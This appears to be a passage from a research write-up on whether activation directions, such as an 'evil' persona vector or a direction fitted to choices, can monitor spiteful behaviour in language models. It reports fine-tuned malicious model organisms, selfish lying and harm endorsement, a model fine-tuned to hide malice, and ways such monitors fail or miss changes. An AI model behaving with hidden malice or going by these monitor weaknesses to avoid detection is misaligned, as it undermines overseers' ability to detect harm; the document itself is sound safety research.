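A projection can predict choices only if both vary. The easiest way to vary them is to tell the model to play a villain in some runs but not in others. However, the villain prompt may raise the projection, the malice of the text and the rate of burning, even if the projection is otherwise unrelated to choices.

Suppose half the runs use a villain prompt. Projections average 5 with the prompt and 0 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The model burns money in 70% of runs with the prompt and 2% without it, and within each group the projection is unrelated to burning. Across all runs, the correlation between projection and burning is still about 0.66. The projection predicts burning only because it indicates which runs had the villain prompt, and the researcher already knew that.

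Walsh and Barkett's results show how large this problem can be. Across all their prompts, wagers were about 84 francs higher for each standard deviation increase in the projection. When they controlled for the prompt's type, subject, source and described gain or loss, the difference fell to about 5 francs, which was indistinguishable from zero. Within matched pairs of prompts, the difference in projection correlated at only 0.07 with the difference in wager.

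Research on deception has found similar problems. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the system prompt used in training explained about 70% of the variation in how well deception detectors performed. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), detectors trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones did not consistently rank a model's actual lies in a game above its truthful answers. A direction extracted from "be evil" and "be kind" prompts could have the same weakness.

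The correlation should therefore hold within each condition, with a higher projection going with more burning both among runs with the villain prompt and among runs without it. The researcher can create differences within a condition by changing the amounts of money, the other player's name, the wording or an unrelated conversation before the game. Prices need separate treatment, because a higher price should reduce burning whatever the projection is.

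The correlation should also hold in games that the researcher did not use to choose the direction, layer or cut-off. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that accuracy on familiar data cannot distinguish a detector that has learned a behaviour from one that has learned something correlated with it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends scoring one fixed direction in every condition and reporting its score beside those of any refitted versions. Refitting the direction for each game would show that the activations contain information about that game's choices, but a monitor has to work in new situations without refitting.

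Ordinary runs, with no villain prompt or other instruction about character, are the closest to the runs a monitor would check. But most models will almost never burn money in them, so the projection would have to predict small differences in the probability of the "burn" label.

Fine-tuned models offer stronger variation without a prompt. Researchers should choose several kinds, because models with similar overall rates of misaligned behaviour can differ greatly in which types they show. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets on eight types of misaligned behaviour.

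Raw projections are not comparable between unrelated models. In Sadeghi and Becker's study, the average variance of an activation's entries was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. The researcher should rescale projections for each base model before combining them. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model should share its scale, since rescaling each version separately would remove the differences the researcher wants to measure.

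### The "Dark Triad" models as test cases

The fine-tuned models in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, from March 2026, are possible test cases. The researchers trained models to give the most extreme answer to every item on questionnaires for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The smallest dataset had only 36 items. They balanced "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers, so a general habit of agreeing can't explain the results. They also trained "light" versions on the opposite answers. They made eight versions of each of seven base models, or 56 models.

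The table gives average results for the untrained models and the dark versions. The first two columns show how often models endorsed harm in moral dilemmas. The last two come from a game in which the model sends a message to a player who knows less. In three trials, lying earned the model more at the other player's expense, and in another three, honesty helped the other player at little or no cost to the model.

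| Training | Endorsed harm, small benefit | Endorsed harm, large benefit | Selfish lies (out of 3) | Helpful honesty (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| All three | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 | 2.31 |

These are large changes for such small datasets, and they extended beyond the questionnaires. The Machiavellian models also came much closer to reporting pleasure at others' suffering. Their average fell from 4.64 to 2.39 on a 5-point empathy scale where lower scores mean more of that pleasure.

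These results don't establish spite, because the models profited from lying and gave up nothing by endorsing harm. Withholding help that required no sacrifice would be closer to ill will, but the averages combine cases where honesty required no sacrifice with cases where it required a small one.

The researchers also argue, from a study of 318 people, that the models mirror people with the same traits. The comparison is weakest for narcissism. Selfish lying was among the measures that best predicted narcissism in people, but the statistical model built from those measures predicted new people's scores less accurately than guessing the average score for everyone.

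Llama-3.3-70B is the only one of the seven base models with public weights, so it is the only one whose activations outsiders can read. Berg and Lulla steered the same model, so a study could compare steering with fine-tuning. The researcher would extract evil, vindictiveness and selfishness directions from the model before fine-tuning, measure projections onto them in its eight fine-tuned versions, and have all nine models play the six-choice battery. If the evil projection tracks spite, it should be highest in the versions that most often accept one-to-one harm, and should predict those choices better than the selfishness projection does.

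Nine related models are too few for a firm conclusion about differences between models, so the researcher would also need to test the projection within each one. The trained models also follow instructions poorly and have overfitted to short answers. They might be able to choose between two labels but fail to write a sensible message, which would bias the comparison against text.

### Comparing the two predictions

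The main comparison uses three numbers for each combination of model, game and wording: the projection at the end of the prompt, the judge's score for the message and the probability of choosing harm. These numbers have different units, so the researcher uses rank correlation, which compares only the order of the cases. The researcher correlates the projection with the judge's scores and with the probabilities of harm, then subtracts the second correlation from the first.

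The researcher can also use AUC, after turning both outcomes into yes-or-no answers with cut-offs fixed in advance. AUC is better than an ordinary correlation when harmful choices are rare, because it does not depend on how common they are. Either measure works if the researcher uses the same one for text and choices.

The difference also needs a margin of error. Ten thousand answers from five models in six games are far from ten thousand independent pieces of evidence, because answers from the same model or game tend to resemble one another. A clustered bootstrap allows for this:

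1. Draw five models at random from the five, allowing repeats, and six games from the six in the same way.
2. Keep all the cases for the models and games drawn, counting repeats.
3. Recompute both correlations and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If that range excludes zero, the projection probably predicts one outcome better than the other. Clustering can change this conclusion. When Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether persona prompts made self-reports about flattery more predictive of behaviour, their standard method estimated that the correlation rose by 0.16, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.32. Their bootstrap interval was wider, from −0.05 to 0.35, which is weaker evidence of a gain. With only five models, even the bootstrap is rough, so the researcher should also report each model's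 results separately.

A projection that predicts choices may be useless if something simpler, such as the projection onto the selfishness direction, predicts them equally well. To test this, the researcher can fit a statistical model that predicts choices from the price and the selfishness projection, then add the evil projection and measure the improvement on unseen games. If the AUC rises only from 0.75 to 0.76, the evil direction contributes very little.

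Another rival predictor is the model's own answer when asked whether it would pay to destroy the other player's money in this game. When Kocielnik and colleagues tested such specific questions, only two of their eleven models kept a reliable link between answers and behaviour once the task moved to a separate conversation. In Claude 4.5 Haiku the correlation fell only from 0.75 to 0.65, and in Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 0.38 to 0.66. In a large Qwen model it fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Persona prompts did not restore the link in any of the other nine models.

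The question should go in a separate conversation, because models tended to adopt whatever policy they had just been asked to evaluate, so asking about burning could change how much the model burns. In a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku, a direction would have to predict burning very accurately to do better than asking the model, at least as long as the model has no reason to hide its intentions.

### How much of the gap is noise

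Choices may be harder to predict than text only because the researcher measured them less precisely. Reliability, a measure of this precision, is the correlation we would expect between two independent measurements of the same cases, such as burning rates from two separate batches of runs. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the outcome's reliability estimates what the correlation would be if the outcome were measured without noise.

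In an invented example, the projection correlates at 0.80 with judge scores (reliability 0.90) and at 0.45 with choices (reliability 0.60).

| Outcome | Observed correlation | Reliability | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 / √0.90 = 0.84 |
| Choices | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 / √0.60 = 0.58 |

The gap shrinks from 0.35 to 0.26, so noise explains only about a quarter of the original gap. In this example, the projection predicts text better than choices even after the correction. The researcher could check the correction by collecting six times as many runs per case, which would raise the reliability of the choices from 0.60 to 0.90 if the errors are independent. The observed correlation should then rise to about 0.55.

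This correction assumes the projection has no noise, which is reasonable for a single fixed prompt. If small changes in wording move the projection, both corrected correlations should be higher. A measure can also be perfectly reliable but inaccurate, such as a trait judge that always scores rudeness as malice.

### Rare choices and false alarms

Even a direction that predicts choices well may produce mostly false alarms if spiteful choices are rare. Suppose 2% of a model's choices are spiteful, and a monitor using this direction flags 80% of them and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 choices, it would flag 160 of the 200 spiteful ones and 490 of the other 9,800. Only 160 of its 650 flags, or about one in four, would be correct.

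The AUC would make the same monitor look much better. If the projections of spiteful and harmless choices both follow bell curves with the same spread, these error rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.96. Researchers should therefore report how many alarms would be correct at a realistic rate of spite, which may be far below 2%.

One correct alarm in four might be good enough if each alarm only prompts a second model to review the conversation, but not if it shuts the agent down. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% without missing more spiteful choices would make about 62% of the alarms correct.

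### A direction learned from choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction to models' choices instead of extracting it from text about a trait. They repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B a choice of two tasks. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, ordinary chatbot requests and harmful requests. From these choices they estimated how much the model valued each task, then fitted a direction whose projection predicted that value. They measured the projection at the token that marks the end of the user's message.

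On new tasks, the projection correlated with the estimated values at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a topic out of the training data, the correlations for that topic were still 0.83 and 0.87. A comparison model given only the task text did worse, so the direction contained information beyond the task description.

The most relevant test used an evil character called Damien Kross, whose prompt described cruelty as an end in itself. Under this prompt, Gemma's preferences correlated weakly and negatively with the ordinary assistant's (−0.15). If the direction had represented only the assistant's preferences, its projections should have had a similar correlation with Kross's preferences. They correlated at +0.24, even though the researchers had fitted the direction only to the assistant's choices.

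A correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variation, so the direction would be a weak monitor of the evil character. But the correlation suggests that the model represents the two characters' preferences in partly the same way. Across seven characters, including the assistant, a direction learned from any one character predicted each other character's preferences better than expected from how similar the two characters' preferences were.

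Another experiment compared answers to 500 harmful requests with answers to harmless requests on the same subjects. The projection was on average 4.52 lower for the harmful answers with the assistant persona, but 1.15 higher with the evil character. The text-only model scored harmful answers lower in both cases. The projection gap reversed only when the researchers used Gemma and read the projection after an answer. When they read it after the request, or used Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

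Steering had a much stronger effect. Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. In Gemma, changes equal to 6% of the typical length of an activation moved the chance of choosing a task from about 1% to 99%. Random directions had no effect. Under the other characters, the same direction moved the chance from about 5% to 95% on average. It could also make the evil character choose a harmless task over a harmful one, which counts against the idea that the direction merely makes the model follow its character prompt.

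A high projection onto the direction seems to mean that an option suits whichever character the model is playing. The direction does not represent evil itself. When the researchers steered along it in open conversation, the evil character became more evil, but the assistant stayed at the bottom of the evilness scale. In a money-burning game, a researcher could compare the projections for "burn" and "keep". A higher projection for "burn" at a one-to-one price would be cause for concern.

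The order of the options would still matter. Gilg and colleagues copied the activation at the end of one message into another message with the same tasks in reverse order, which flipped the model's choice in 57% of cases. In a follow-up, the copied activation changed about 31% of choices even when the new message contained completely different tasks. Part of what the activation carried was therefore something like "pick the second option", which isn't evidence of a preference for either task.

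Other results limit trust in the method. The direction predicted preferences slightly better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering changed Qwen's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. This test used only ten pairs of tasks. Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged, so the model does not need the direction to choose, even though steering along it has a large effect.

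The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, which chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs. The direction fitted to the ordinary assistant failed almost completely to predict this model's preferences, with a correlation of −0.10. A direction fitted to the sadist itself reached 0.71, so the model did represent its preferences, but the original direction no longer predicted them. The failure is not universal, since in Llama-3.1-8B a direction from the ordinary model correlated at 0.25 with the preferences of a version fine-tuned to hide malice in helpful-looking advice. Even so, a monitor built before fine-tuning could miss the change it was meant to detect.

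### Whether a choice-trained direction is the better monitor

The best direct comparison of the two kinds of direction concerns risk-taking. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built directions in nine ways and used them to steer four models. Some directions came from descriptions of risk-loving people, including one built with the persona-vector procedure. Others came from the model's own choices in a card game or a balloon-pumping game, both of which reward players for continuing but penalize them for going too far.

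Directions extracted from descriptions of people changed what the models said about themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but had no clear effect on their choices in any of another 40. Directions extracted from the models' own choices had a clear effect on choices in all 16 tests and little effect on self-reports. If malice works like risk-taking, an evil direction extracted from villainous text could predict and steer malicious text but have almost no connection with money burning.

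The obvious replacement would be a direction learned from burning and keeping, but it might not carry over to other games. In the risk study, directions learned from one game kept only 7% of their effect on choices in the other game, so they may have captured how to play a particular game more than a general taste for risk. Removing twelve simple cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, left 74% of the directions' effect, so part of it came from those cues.

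Gilg and colleagues' direction carried over to new topics much better, perhaps because they fitted it to thousands of varied tasks. They also found that, with the total held at 2,000 training tasks, using four training characters instead of one raised the average correlation for a character left out of training from 0.49 to 0.71. A spite direction should therefore come from many games, with different prices, verbs, labels and characters. The researcher should contrast cases of burning and keeping that match on price and wording, so that the direction doesn't reflect either.

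A direction learned from choices would still need examples of the model choosing harm, and an ordinary model may provide none. If the examples come from a model prompted to act as a villain, the direction may not work on a model that became spiteful through training. It would also reflect the final choice more than the motive. A spiteful model that keeps its money because burning is too expensive, or because it suspects a test, makes the same choice as a model with no wish to harm anyone. The direction would score the two alike, whereas a good persona direction might distinguish them.

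Reading the value of an option is also harder outside games. Gilg and colleagues could do it because the prompt listed both options. An agent doing real work may think of a harmful action that nobody has described, and a monitor then has no obvious place to read that action's value. A persona direction doesn't need a list of options, so it could help decide which conversations to examine, even if a choice-trained direction better predicts what the model will do in them.

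Researchers can compare the persona direction with the choice-trained direction by testing both on the same unseen games and the same fine-tuned models. The choice-trained direction should predict choices better in games like those used to build it. If it also better predicts a different kind of harm, such as a model deleting another agent's files when doing so sets back its own task, it would be the better monitor of spiteful behaviour. If it fails there and the persona direction does not, the choice-trained direction probably encodes the rules of money-burning games.
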